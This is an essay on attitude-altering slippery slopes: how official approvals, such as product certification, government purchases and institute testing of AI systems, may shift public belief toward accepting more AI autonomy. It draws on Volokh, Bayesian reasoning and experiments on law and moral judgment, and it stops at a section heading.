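# Official approval as a signal that the next step is acceptable: attitude-altering slippery slopes and AI

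## The claim, and the kinds of official approval it covers

An attitude-altering slippery slope occurs when adopting one measure changes what people believe is right, safe or normal, so that they accept a further measure they would otherwise have resisted. The American law professor Eugene Volokh described the process under that name in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), beginning with a newspaper column about guns.

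In 1994 the United States Congress banned a list of semi-automatic firearms known as assault weapons, and two years later politicians in Washington were arguing over repeal. In *Both Sides Blowing Smoke In Gun Debate* (The Seattle Times, 1996), the columnist Charles Krauthammer argued that both sides were bluffing. The ban named 19 types of weapon and left out dozens that did the same job, so he expected it to have no effect on crime. He still supported it, and wrote that its one real justification was "to desensitize the public to the regulation of weapons" before an eventual confiscation. He thought Americans would first get used to giving up certain guns as a symbol, and that without this change in mentality the handgun bans he hoped for would never come.

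Volokh's quotation of the column leaves out some relevant parts. Krauthammer also wanted the ban to start a debate in which people could make the case against guns. This is a different way for a law to lead to changed minds, because a voter persuaded in that debate is responding to the argument rather than to the law itself. Krauthammer also thought that handgun bans were decades away, perhaps fifty years, even if the first ban passed, and that crime would have to fall first. He therefore saw the first ban as necessary for handgun bans but far from sufficient.

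Thirty years on, the slide Krauthammer forecast has not happened, which matters to anyone who cites his column as an example of a slippery slope. In December 1993, months before the assault-weapons ban, 39 percent of Americans told Gallup that the law should forbid handgun possession to everyone except the police and other authorized people. In October 2024, 20 percent did (Gallup 2024). Support for the assault-weapons ban itself fell from 57 percent in 1996 to 43 percent in 2011 (Gallup 2011), and Congress let the law lapse in 2004. These polls don't show how the ban affected opinion, because support for a handgun ban had already dropped from 60 percent in 1959 to 41 percent in 1975 (on slightly different wordings), and nobody knows where it would have gone without the 1994 law. Krauthammer's forecast also covers fifty years, so it runs until 2046.

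Both people who want the later step and people who fear it can use the argument. *Written Testimony of David B. Kopel* (Kopel, 2013), a statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, opens with Krauthammer's words as a warning about where such bans lead.

### Step A and step B

Volokh's article addresses a legislator, voter or judge who rather likes one measure, or at least doesn't mind it, but strongly opposes another. The first measure, step A, is up for approval now, and approving it may make the second, step B, easier to accept. Whether she should support A depends on how much she likes A, how much she dislikes B, and how likely A is to lead other people to support B. The article is about that likelihood.

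For Volokh, a slippery slope depends on whether other citizens, judges and legislators will draw a line between A and B. The common reply that one can draw that line oneself therefore doesn't answer the argument, even if it is true. Nor does A have to change the minds of a majority, since a minority is enough if it holds the swing votes.

Eugene Volokh counts as a slippery slope any case in which A materially raises the probability of B, by whatever route. The philosopher Hugh LaFollette (2005), in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, finds this too broad because it turns every argument that an action will have bad consequences into a slippery-slope argument. He would reserve the term for cases where a series of small, similar steps leads from the permissible to the immoral. He also suspects that people use slippery-slope arguments when they have little evidence, since someone with solid evidence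 of a causal link would simply present it. His objection about breadth mostly doesn't apply once the claim is limited to a single mechanism, a change in belief. His objection about evidence still applies, and the only good answer to it is to look for the evidence.

Other mechanisms can produce the same sequence of laws. Suppose a government makes owners register their guns and later confiscates them. Registration may have helped lead to confiscation without changing anyone's view of gun ownership. It may have done so by giving the police a list of addresses, which makes confiscation cheaper, or by being enough of a nuisance to put people off buying guns, which shrinks the bloc that votes to protect them. In an attitude-altering slope, registration changes people's opinion of whether confiscation is acceptable, even if the costs and voting blocs stay the same.

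Volokh, who named the attitude-altering slope, used the path from gun registration to confiscation as his leading example. He considered half a dozen ways one could lead to the other and found only two fairly plausible, neither of which was changed attitudes. He picked the police list and a related legal effect, that a registration record might give the police grounds to search a house. He thought changed attitudes might explain other cases better. He also noted that registration might make confiscation less likely, by rousing gun-rights groups or by disappointing voters who had hoped it would work.

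It is hard to tell the routes apart after the event. In 1993 an official of the health commission in Princeton, New Jersey, assured The New York Times that a measure about minors' access to cigarette machines was no slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a post on the law blog where Volokh serialized his article, puts the assurance and the ban side by side. The sequence is weak evidence that the first measure changed anyone's attitudes. The machine rule may have made people more willing to accept a full ban, or the commission may have wanted one all along, or medical opinion may have persuaded everyone at once. Volokh says in a footnote that he would have liked to offer case studies but didn't because one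 can seldom tell whether A caused B.

The effect of approval is also distinct from the effect of experience. Volokh gives the example of people who oppose a broad market in human organs, watch a limited one work well, and change their minds. Some would call that learning and others desensitization. Either way, the market's results persuaded them, and the official act that permitted it only made those results possible. The narrower claim at issue for artificial intelligence (AI) is that approval itself helps persuade people, before there is a track record or in addition to one.

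### Four kinds of official act

Volokh wrote about statutes and court judgments. He says in another footnote that much of his analysis may also apply to administrative and executive decisions, which he did not study closely. This gap matters for AI because much of what governments do about AI systems is administrative, such as certifying products, signing contracts and running tests.

People in this field usually worry that the next step will increase autonomy, meaning how far an AI system acts without a person checking or approving each action. Step A might be a car that steers while the driver watches the road, and step B a car in which nobody watches. Similarly, a hospital might let software mark suspicious spots on a scan for a radiologist, and later let it issue the report.

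Official acts toward such systems fall into four kinds, and the bodies behind them vouch for quite different things.

| Official act | What the body checks | What it asserts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission by law | Whether a type of activity is acceptable, usually without examining any one product | People may do this, under these conditions | Whether a particular system is safe, or its use wise |
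| Product approval | One product, for one declared use, against fixed requirements | The product meets the requirements for that use | Other uses, later versions, the same product with less supervision |
| Government purchase | Whether an offer meets the agency's needs, budget and contract terms | The product is good enough for the agency's own job | Whether it suits anyone else, and how it behaves outside that job |
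| Testing by a public institute | Selected abilities or safeguards of a model, under test conditions | What the testers measured | Whether the developer should release the model, and anything the testers did not try |

Legal permission is easy to confuse with the absence of a law. Plenty of software is lawful only because no legislature has dealt with it, so no official has judged it. Somebody who reasons "it must be all right or they wouldn't allow it" mistakes this lack of a decision for approval.

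Product approval comes closest to a verdict on safety, and it also depends the most on its conditions. The European approval of Tesla's driver assistance, for example, applies only when a human driver is supervising the system.

A government purchase can suggest much more approval than the agency has actually stated. An agency may choose a product because it was cheap or because it worked with its existing computers, but outsiders see only that the government uses it.

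Testing by a public institute is the weakest kind of official approval, although the word "tested" may suggest the opposite to people who think of government car-safety tests. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that the American road-safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside, publishes the data and prescribes national standards, whereas AI companies agreed voluntarily to share details of their models with a small government center. That center, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. It helped to develop a test, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, that uses 600 chemistry questions to measure how much help a model gives a user whose purpose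 could be harmless or harmful. A score on this test is useful, but it is not a ruling on whether anybody should release the model. Public institutes also can't count on getting every model to test. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the two developers might not give the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to their newest systems.

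### Whose beliefs

Volokh focuses on voters, legislators and judges, and he notes that they defer for different reasons. A voter may defer to lawmakers because they probably looked into the matter and she did not. A judge may think she is as well informed as the legislature but defer because its members were elected. When the California Supreme Court changed the state's rule on shared fault in accidents, it relied partly on the fact that 25 state legislatures had already made the same change.

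For AI there are four audiences to consider:

- the public, who mostly meet an approval as a headline or a label;
- legislators, who decide whether to permit the next step;
- regulators in other countries or other fields, who might take a colleague's approval as a reason to look less hard themselves;
- corporate buyers, who decide whether the next step finds any customers.

Corporate buyers are hard to classify because an approval can change what a purchasing manager believes about a product and can also help protect her if it fails, since she can tell a court or a board that the regulator had cleared it. A hospital that buys more autonomous software for that protection may be as doubtful about the software as before. Sales figures can't show whether an approval changed buyers' beliefs or only gave them this protection.

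### The three links

For official approval of A to make B more acceptable by way of belief, three things have to happen in order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* gives most of the sequence: people conclude from a rule's existence that the justifications behind it are probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same justifications. With the act of reading the approval made explicit, the chain is this:

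1. People read the approval as a verdict that A is right or safe.
2. The verdict moves their own beliefs about A.
3. The changed belief carries over to B.

The share of voters the chain affects is the product of the shares who take each step. For example, using invented numbers, if 60 percent of voters read an approval as a verdict, half of those think better of A because of it, and half of those extend the better opinion to B, then 15 percent of all voters think better of B. That could decide a close vote, but in most other circumstances it would go unnoticed, and a backlash among the other 85 percent could easily cancel it.

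Each link can fail separately. Suppose a regulator has just approved the car that steers while its driver watches. One person assumes the approval is paperwork that any large manufacturer can get, so he doesn't take it as a judgment that the car is safe. Another accepts that the regulator has judged the car safe, but her attitude doesn't change, because she already thought so or because a crash she saw on the news matters more to her than any certificate. The approval has made neither of them more willing to accept a car that drives with nobody watching.

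A third person does come to believe that the car is safe because the regulator approved it. Whether this makes him more likely to accept the next car depends on why he thinks the regulator approved this one. Volokh calls this the justification as people perceive it, which need not be the one the officials gave. Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman likewise argue in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that a slope in law or public policy involves more than one action following another, because each action usually needs a justification. If the third person thinks the regulator approved the car because computers now drive well, he has a reason to welcome a car that drives alone, but if he thinks it was approved because a driver is watching, he has no new reason to accept a car without one, and perhaps has a reason to oppose it.

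## Why a rule's existence can count as evidence that it is right

A person who trusts a car because a regulator approved it is drawing a conclusion about the car from what officials did. Volokh asks why voters would let a government decision change their minds in this way. If they know what they want, they could accept step A and the steps after it until they reach the policy they had preferred all along, and then stop.

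Volokh's main example comes from the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when Congress was considering the Patriot Act. The bill arguably let the government record, without a warrant, which web pages a person visited. People on both sides argued from Smith v. Maryland, a 1979 case in which the Supreme Court had let the government record the telephone numbers a person dialed in a similar way. Supporters said that tracking web pages was the same. Opponents replied that web pages reveal what a person is reading about, while phone numbers show only whom the person calls. According to Volokh, few people on either side asked whether the Court had decided the telephone case correctly. He concludes that people thought telephone tracking was proper because it was legal.

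The evidence for this is slight. Volokh's footnotes cite a handful of participants in the debate, including himself, and a debater may argue from a precedent she dislikes because she has no hope of overturning it. People also took the Court to have settled whether the recording was a good idea, when it had held only that the Constitution didn't forbid it.

### A fallacy and its reasonable counterpart

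Volokh first considers whether people are just committing the is-ought fallacy, concluding that a thing is right merely because the law allows or requires it. The idea that this is a fallacy goes back to the philosopher David Hume, who in 1739 denied that anyone can deduce what ought to be from what is.

Volokh thinks this fallacy alone is no reason to oppose step A. If you think A is right, it does you no harm when others come to agree through bad reasoning. You have more to worry about if you think A is slightly wrong, because a public that accepts a small wrong may go on to accept larger ones. This argument doesn't fully cover the AI cases. Someone may welcome a car that steers itself while the driver watches, but still worry if her neighbors accept it for a reason that would also apply to a car with nobody watching.

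People who infer from a rule's existence that it is right may be reasoning well. Suppose you ask someone who knows little about drugs whether peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus, is dangerous. He knows that it is illegal. He thinks Congress probably consulted experts before banning it, and presumably banned it because it thought peyote was dangerous. He doesn't trust Congress always to be right, but he thinks it is right most of the time, so he concludes that peyote is probably dangerous. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. Someone who uses it treats a rule's existence as evidence that the reasons behind it are sound. Unlike in the is-ought fallacy, the rule only makes the conclusion more probable.

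Treating a rule's existence as evidence that it is right makes sense because of rational ignorance, which means not studying a question because the effort would outweigh the benefit. A voter who spent a month reading about peyote would have a better-informed opinion but would still cast only one vote. A hospital choosing diagnostic software has more to lose from a bad choice, so it has more reason to check for itself.

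American federal law exempts the ceremonial use of peyote by members of Indian tribes from its ban on the drug, and someone who knows this may be less sure how dangerous Congress thought the plant was. The weakest step in this argument is the guess about why Congress acted. Most people who hear of an approval know only that it happened and have to guess the reason.

Volokh applies the heuristic to less factual questions too. Most people have no worked-out theory of when the police may search a house, so they may adopt the Supreme Court's view if they think the justices usually get such things right. An American who knows only that Turkey has been an official ally for decades can take that as some evidence that it is friendly. Legal scholars use the term "expressive effect" for this kind of influence, which comes from a law's message and not from its penalties.

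Bans can have the same effect as permissions. If a government banned some kind of autonomous software, the ban would be evidence that the software was dangerous. Volokh also expects that when people widely flout a ban, others will support stricter enforcement, partly because the ban has made the principle behind it more persuasive. An attitude-altering slope could therefore lead to tighter control of AI as easily as to more autonomy.

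### What an approval is worth as evidence

Whether the man in the peyote example is entitled to his conclusion depends on how well Congress can tell dangerous drugs from harmless ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, makes this exact. For a system that a regulator has approved:

P(safe | approved) = P(approved | safe) × P(safe) ÷ [P(approved | safe) × P(safe) + P(approved | unsafe) × P(unsafe)]

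Here P(safe) is how likely a person thought the system was to be safe before they heard of the approval. P(approved | safe) is the share of safe systems that the regulator approves, and P(approved | unsafe) is the share of unsafe systems that it approves.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 systems come up for approval and half are safe, so the initial belief that any one of them is safe is 0.5. A regulator that approves 90 percent of the safe systems and 30 percent of the unsafe ones passes 450 safe systems and 150 unsafe ones. Since 450 of the 600 approved systems are safe, approval raises the belief to 0.75. A more lenient regulator that approves 95 percent of the safe systems and 85 percent of the unsafe ones passes 475 safe systems and 425 unsafe ones, so its approval raises the belief only to about 0.53.

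| Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved | Belief after approval | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.50 | (never refuses) |

An approval is evidence of safety only if the approver refuses unsafe systems more often than safe ones. The regulator in the third row refuses half of the safe systems and half of the unsafe ones, so its decisions carry no information about safety. A lenient regulator's refusals can still be informative. In the second row, an approval barely raises confidence that a system is safe, but a refusal halves it, because a system has to be fairly bad or fairly unlucky to fail.

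Hardly anyone outside the regulator knows these rates. The public hears about approvals in the news, and a company that expects a refusal can often withdraw its application before there is a refusal to report. Someone who mistakes the second row's regulator for the first row's will arrive at a probability of 0.75 when the evidence supports 0.53. Her reasoning is sound, but she is wrong about the regulator. This seems a more likely source of error about AI approvals than the crude inference that whatever is legal is right, and a harder one to spot.

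The formula also shows when several approvals are stronger evidence than one. If two regulators of the first kind examine a system independently and both approve it, belief rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.9. If the second regulator just accepts the first one's finding, belief should stay at 0.75, however many other regulators do the same.

A similar argument supports trusting a legislature. In a footnote, Volokh points to work by the legal scholars Dhammika Dharmapala and Richard McAdams, who connect what people learn from laws with the Condorcet jury theorem. According to the theorem, if each member of a group is more likely right than wrong and they judge independently, the majority is more likely right than any one of them. With 101 members who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. When legislators vote with their party or rely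 on the same briefing, their judgments are not independent, and the majority's chance of being right falls back toward 60 percent.

### Deferring to knowledge and deferring to authority

The man in the peyote example defers to Congress because it probably knows more than he does. Judges may instead defer to a legislature because voters elected it, a reason that has little to do with whether the legislature is right.

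Volokh's example is Moragne v. States Marine Lines (1970), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether maritime law allowed damages for a wrongful death when no statute settled the matter. The Court observed that every state had by then enacted a wrongful-death statute, and it treated the policy behind those statutes as part of the law even in cases that none of them covered. The justices were honoring the choices of elected bodies, but they also treated the statutes partly as evidence that legislatures had widely rejected whatever reasons once existed for refusing damages.

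If a person learns that the approver had no special knowledge, deference to knowledge should disappear but deference to authority may remain, which is one way to tell the two apart. Conversely, a private laboratory with an excellent record gives people a reason to believe its results but has no authority over them.

Whether people defer to knowledge or to authority affects which AI approvals should persuade them most. Product approvals usually come from appointed officials who have examined the product, while statutes come from elected legislators who mostly haven't. A certificate for one model of self-driving car should therefore persuade people more than a law permitting such cars in general if they defer to knowledge, and less if they defer to authority.

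Someone can respect a regulator's authority to approve a car and still think the car is dangerous, in which case the approval gives them no reason to welcome a more autonomous one. The British jurist James Bryce, whom Volokh quotes, described how respect might turn into belief. Bryce wrote that a conscientious citizen feels he ought to obey the majority and "naturally prefers to think that which he obeys to be right." He was writing about majorities at the polls, and it isn't obvious that people feel the same way about a transport agency.

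Bilz and Nadler (2009), in *Law, Psychology, and Morality*, also suggest that a law can be evidence of what other citizens think. Since people like to agree with the majority, a new law that seems to reflect the majority's view may persuade them even if they have no opinion of the legislators. This effect is more likely with a statute than with a technical certificate, because few people would think that a vehicle authority had consulted public opinion before approving a steering system.

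Courts sometimes use a law as evidence of what the government wants. Lister (2006), in *The Deliberative Ethics of the Slippery Slope*, discusses a Vermont case that Volokh had classed as attitude-altering. The state argued that it restricted marriage to opposite-sex couples so that children would have both male and female role models. The court replied that Vermont had already removed the legal barriers to adoption by same-sex couples, so ensuring both kinds of role model could hardly be the state's policy. Lister points out that the judges considered the adoption law because their legal test required them to look at existing policy, not because they were using it as a shortcut to what was right. An agency that has already allowed one kind of unsupervised software might likewise struggle to convince a court that it objects to unsupervised software on principle.

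People's beliefs about the law may also come from their moral views, rather than the reverse. Bilz and Nadler report that most people don't know most of the criminal law and assume that it matches their existing moral views. If a survey finds that people who believe something is legal also tend to think it acceptable, they may have inferred the law from their morals. Only an experiment in which researchers tell people what the law is can separate these explanations, and Bilz and Nadler considered the direct evidence from such experiments thin.

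### Explanations that need no reasoning about the approver

Volokh also calls the process "the normative power of the actual," a phrase with an older and rather different history. He took it from a 1933 article by the American philosopher Morris Cohen, who credited the German-speaking legal theorist Georg Jellinek. *The Normative Force of the Factual*, by Bersier Ladavac, Bezemek and Schauer, traces the concept to Jellinek's *Allgemeine Staatslehre* (General Theory of the State) of 1900. The book's title is another English translation of the German phrase, *die normative Kraft des Faktischen*. Jellinek wanted to know how something that isn't law becomes law. His answer began with a human tendency to infer rules from recurring events. People see a practice repeated, come to regard it as the norm, and then treat a departure from it as a violation.

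*Georg Jellinek und die klassische Staatslehre* (Kersten, 2000) notes that Jellinek also used the idea to explain revolutions. A revolution breaks the old legal order, so the old order cannot make the new one valid, and Jellinek needed the facts to explain its validity. He was therefore explaining how facts produce law, whereas Volokh explains how an existing law produces moral approval. Jellinek's process also requires repetition, but a regulator's decision is a single event. On his account, the supervised car would start to seem normal after people had seen such cars on the road for years, and the certificate would matter mainly because it allowed them there.

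Modern psychologists have proposed several mechanisms closer to Jellinek's than to the peyote argument, none of which requires people to ask how good the approver is. In 2009, Scott Eidelman, Christian Crandall and Jennifer Pattershall described an existence bias, in which people treat the mere existence of something as a sign that it is good. People in their studies rated an existing state of affairs more favorably than an alternative, and found a shape more attractive when they were told it was more common. If this bias drives people's attitudes, an AI product that millions use without any approval should benefit as much as an approved one, and an approved product that nobody has yet seen should benefit very little.

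John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994 that people want to see the social arrangements they live under as fair, sometimes even when those arrangements disadvantage them. This motive is called system justification. Aaron Kay and colleagues tested a version of the idea in 2009. When they strengthened the motive experimentally, participants became more inclined to see existing distributions of political power, public funding policies and the low share of women in politics and business as the way things ought to be. Volokh says that most people's wish to think the legal system basically fair may strengthen the is-ought heuristic. The motive would make people slow to doubt an approval, probably more so when they depend on the institution that uses the approved thing, as a patient depends on the only hospital nearby.

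In 2016, Christina Tworek and Andrei Cimpian proposed a third mechanism, based on how people explain things. When asked why people give roses on Valentine's Day, we tend to think of something about roses, such as their beauty, and overlook history and marketing. This makes it easy to conclude that roses are a good thing to give. Their five studies, with 629 children and adults, supported the idea that explaining things this way leads people to see what is typical as good. But children don't accept every rule. Bilz and Nadler cite research in which elementary-school children readily told just laws from unjust ones.

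The habit would lead people to explain an approval by something in the product. They would suppose that the car passed because it drives well, and overlook that the approval required a human driver to supervise it.

Lister divides the causes of Volokh's slope into boundedly rational reasons, meaning sensible shortcuts for people with limited time, and psychological causes, such as the wish to believe the system is just. The distinction matters because people acting on reasons should respond to new information. If people who trust an approval learn that the regulator turns down almost nobody, those relying on the is-ought heuristic should lower their opinion of the product, while those moved by existence bias or system justification have no particular reason to. Publishing refusal rates would therefore help regulators avoid giving a false impression to the first group, but probably not to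 the second.

Bilz and Nadler doubt that the rational version describes what most people do. They think law persuades through quick, intuitive judgments about its source, the way people buy the toothpaste that four out of five dentists recommend, or children who like Michael Jordan buy Nike shoes. Dentists know about toothpaste, so following them is a rough form of the heuristic even if nobody thinks it through, but a child who buys Jordan's shoes is mostly following someone he admires.

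### When the slope should be likelier

Volokh offers four conjectures about when attitude-altering slopes are more likely, and calls them "unproven, but I think plausible." All four assume that people use the law to fill gaps in their knowledge. If people approve of existing rules mainly because of existence bias or system justification, there is less reason to expect the conjectures to hold.

The first is that the slope is more likely where opinions on the subject are weak, at least among the voters who could tip the result. By Bayes' rule, an approval from the stricter regulator in the table raises an undecided person's probability that the system is safe from 0.5 to 0.75, but someone who began 98 percent sure that it was unsafe will still be about 94 percent sure afterward. Bilz and Nadler likewise expect law to have little influence on opinions about questions that people experience as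 matters of moral fact, with abortion as the usual example. Among AI systems, weapons that choose their own targets may belong in that class. Software that sorts insurance claims or schedules hospital beds almost certainly doesn't, so its approval should change the minds of a larger share of the people who hear of it. But few people will hear of it, which limits the total effect.

Volokh's second conjecture is that pragmatists, who weigh many factors case by case, will be more prone to slippage than ideologues. In a population of devout Marxists, followers of Ayn Rand and Christian fundamentalists, he says, few would look to the government for guidance, because their beliefs already answer most questions. If he is right, approvals of AI will influence people less as more of them take fixed ideological positions. An agency's certification of an AI system will not persuade someone who believes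 that machines must never make decisions about people, or someone who believes that the state should not certify software, but it might persuade people who judge each product on its merits.

Third, the slope should be more likely where much of the public trusts the legal system, and less likely where people see legislation as a deal for special interests. Trust here means believing that the approver passes safe systems far more often than unsafe ones. An approval that follows heavy lobbying by an AI company should therefore persuade fewer people than the same approval without it. Distrust can even reverse the effect. If someone suspects that well-connected firms with poor products get approved more easily, so that 60 percent of unsafe systems pass and only 40 percent of safe ones, an approval should lower her belief that a system is safe from 0.5 to 0.4, which would be a rational form of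 backlash. So the same certificate could reassure people in one country and alarm people in another.

The last conjecture is that slopes are more likely on subjects that seem complex or seem to need expert judgment, because voters will assume that they can't work out the answer themselves. AI fits this description about as well as any subject could. But deferring to an approval makes sense only if the approver knows more than the voter, and a subject can be hard for both. If officials can't reliably tell a safe system from an unsafe one either, they will approve both at similar rates, and their approval will be weak evidence of safety, however technical it looks. Volokh's conjecture predicts deference even then, because it concerns how complicated a question seems to voters. For AI, people would then rely most on approvals in the areas where approvals carry the least information.

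He concludes from this that replacing a simple principle with a more complex one can make later slippage easier. A rule that a doctor must read every scan is simple, and any patient can tell when a hospital breaks it. Suppose a health ministry replaces it with six grades of software autonomy, each with its own tests and conditions. The new scheme might be safer and better thought out, but when the ministry later proposes to move a product from the third grade to the fourth, most patients will be unable to judge the move themselves and will have to ask the experts who designed the grades.

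## Whether legal status changes moral judgment in experiments

Bilz and Nadler distinguish two ways a law could change what people think is right. People may defer to what lawmakers know, or they may take the law as a sign of what their fellow citizens approve of. Researchers call a person's belief about what others approve of a perceived norm, and this belief can be quite wrong.

Nadler, in *Expressive law and social norms*, illustrates the information channel with the markings on a mountain road. Drivers can infer from a double yellow line that officials thought passing there too dangerous, and from a dashed line that they thought it safe enough. For the group channel, Bilz and Nadler imagine an office where a few people share sexual jokes and the rest keep quiet or laugh politely, which everyone mistakes for approval. After a law against sexual harassment drives the jokes out of sight,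 the staff gradually come to see an office without them as normal. Much of the law's effect here comes from the changed behavior of colleagues, which takes time and which a short experiment can't reproduce.

The channels lead to different predictions. If people defer to lawmakers' knowledge, a law should change their views less when they think its makers are incompetent or corrupt. If they read the law as a sign of public opinion, it should have very little effect when the public had no say in it, and little further effect when people are told directly what the public thinks.

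### The early experiments

The experiments date to a 1964 paper by Nigel Walker and Michael Argyle. They had surveyed people in Britain a few months after the government abolished the crime of attempted suicide, and found no relation between whether people thought attempting suicide was legal and whether they thought it was wrong. They then described someone littering, carelessly injuring another person with a thrown brick, or being drunk in public, and told participants either that the act was a crime or that it wasn't. This made no difference to their moral judgments. Bilz and Nadler advise against reading much into these null results, because the samples were small and a single remark about the law is a mild intervention.

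Three years later Leonard Berkowitz and Walker had people rate similar acts twice. Between the ratings, some participants were told that each act was "now legal" or "now illegal". Others were told that more than 80 percent of their peers strongly agreed, or strongly disagreed, that it was immoral, and a third group was only asked to reconsider. The second ratings shifted toward the law, but shifted more toward peer opinion. This would be expected if people treat the law partly as a rough report of what others think. But participants who rated public drunkenness, heard that it was now illegal and then rated it again could easily guess what the experimenter hoped to see.

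### Calling the same act illegal

Mane Kara-Yakoubian, Jonathan Fugelsang and Alexander Walker have since run a larger set of experiments, described in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026). The four experiments had 1,053 participants, most of them from a Canadian university's volunteer pool. The ten scenarios were set in invented countries and included burning a national flag, using a racial slur, hunting deer and abandoning a shopping cart. Participants read that an act was illegal or that it was "not illegal", then rated how wrong it was and how moral the person was, each on a seven-point scale. In all four experiments, they rated the same act as more wrong, and the person who did it as less moral, when the act was illegal.

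Her summary gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so the label may have moved ratings by a full point or by a small fraction of one. *Between Law and Conscience*, an earlier version of the work with three experiments and 1,226 participants, also reports the effect and proposes that people use an act's legal status as a heuristic cue when they judge it. This is close to Volokh's is-ought heuristic, though a cue can influence people who never think about why it should be reliable.

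In three of the experiments, each participant rated both legal and illegal acts, which made the purpose of the study fairly easy to guess. In the other, some participants saw acts labeled legal and others saw acts labeled illegal, and the effect still appeared. This weakens but doesn't remove the objection that participants were only giving the experimenters what they seemed to want.

In the same experiment, participants who read that the person had broken the law unintentionally judged the act less harshly than those who read of a deliberate offense, but more harshly than those who read that it was legal. So part of the effect comes from disapproval of people who knowingly break rules, and part seems to attach to the act itself. Only the second part is relevant to approvals, because people who use a product that a regulator has cleared aren't knowingly breaking a rule.

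### Judgments on either side of a legal limit

*Law and Norms* (Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger, 2021) studies real laws without waiting for one to change. It uses the fact that many laws draw a line through a continuous quantity such as age or speed. Without the law, nobody would have much reason to think that selling beer to someone aged 17 years and 11 months is very different from selling it to someone aged 18 years and 1 month. If ratings of the act drop sharply exactly at the line, the law is probably the cause.

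Their main experiment used 1,248 people in the UK, and further experiments in the UK and China added 4,569. Each participant read one version of each short scenario and rated the behavior on four levels from "very socially appropriate" to "very socially inappropriate". The researchers converted the answers to evenly spaced numbers from +1 to −1, so a drop of 1 is one and a half levels. The ranges below cover their three British samples.

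| Behavior | Just legal | Just illegal | Drop in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult has sex with a younger person | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
| Shopkeeper sells alcohol to a youth | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Traveler doesn't declare cash | Slightly under the limit | 100 euros more | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Driver has been drinking | 0.079% blood alcohol | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
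| Driver speeds on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

Some of each drop could reflect the ordinary tendency to think worse of more extreme behavior. To take this out, the researchers fitted an equation for each situation:

rating = α + β₁ × distance + β₂ × illegal + β₃ × distance × illegal + error

Here "distance" is how far the behavior lies from the legal limit, and "illegal" is 1 if it is over the limit and 0 if not. The terms with β₁ and β₃ capture the gradual slope on each side of the limit, and β₂ is the jump at the limit. For sex, alcohol and cash, β₂ was between −0.78 and −1.14 across the samples. In the general population it was about half as large for the two driving offenses, between −0.46 and −0.59. Among students the jump for speeding was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

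A weakness of the method is that participants in two of the samples could win £30 for choosing the same answer as most others, and might have tried to do so by calling everything legal appropriate, whatever they thought the norm was. The researchers tried to address this by telling everyone that an act may be appropriate even if it is illegal. They also tested arbitrary thresholds unrelated to the law, and these produced no comparable jumps.

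In the third sample, they changed the method by asking 342 people for their own opinion with no prize, and paying some of another 334 for correctly guessing the most common opinion among the 342. Both groups showed the jump, so the legal limits affected what people thought as well as what they believed others thought. In four of the five situations, the largest drop in any sample came from the people guessing others' opinions. For undeclared cash, for example, the guessers' ratings fell by 0.97 and the personal opinions by 0.86. That gap is small and may be noise, but if it is real, people slightly overestimate how much weight others give to the law.

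It would be easy to take these drops as proof that people learn right from wrong from the statute book. Lane and colleagues explain them differently. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells beer to a customer a month too young accepts the risk of a fine and a criminal record for the same small profit that another shopkeeper makes legally. Anyone who learns of it will conclude that he cares less about other people. In their model, the esteem a person loses by going just past the limit is

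(L − U) + p × (N − U)

L is how much observers think a person cares about others if he stays just inside the limit, and U is how much they think he cares if he goes just past it. N is their estimate for someone when they know only that he has no convictions, and p is the chance of conviction. L − U is the esteem he loses among people who saw what he did, and p × (N − U) is the esteem he can expect to lose among people who would learn of it only from his record. If p is zero, crossing the limit carries no extra penalty, so the same sort of people go just past it as stay just inside it, and L equals U.

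In this model, people think worse of a lawbreaker because of what he was willing to do. The model doesn't require lawmakers to know anything or the majority to agree with them. In a further experiment, participants rated people just over the legal limit as less trustworthy, honest and altruistic than people just within it. The model also fits the weaker results for driving, where a person can exceed the limit by accident and police measurements may be imprecise.

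This can't fully explain why legality matters, because Kara-Yakoubian's participants also marked down acts that broke the law by accident. But it means we can't treat the drops of around 1 as the size of an official verdict's effect on beliefs. An approval has no equivalent of the shopkeeper's guilty knowledge. Buying an approved car shows nothing about the buyer's character that would lead others to think better of the car.

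### Laws without penalties

If much of a law's influence comes from its penalties, a law without any should have less influence. Feldman and Nadler (2005), in *Expressive Law and File Sharing Norms*, tested which features of copyright law changed people's perception of the consensus about unlawfully sharing copyrighted files. Formal sanctions and informal social ones both changed it. The law without any sanction did not, and neither did drawing attention to the moral reasons against sharing. This is roughly what the model of Lane and colleagues predicts when p is zero, though Feldman and Nadler studied only one practice, which was common at the time, and merely mentioning a law may again have been too mild to have an effect.

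People may also infer harm from penalties. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2019) show that what people know about the punishment for an act influences how much harm they think it did. We already knew the reverse, that people want more severe punishment for acts they think more harmful. Someone who hears that a company received a heavy fine may suppose that its product hurt people, even if they know nothing else about the case.

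A regulator's approval carries no penalty, so if these results hold generally, refusals, recalls and fines should change opinions about a product more than approvals do. If the regulator is lenient, there is a second reason to expect this, because its rare refusals carry more information than its frequent approvals.

### Whether it matters who made the law

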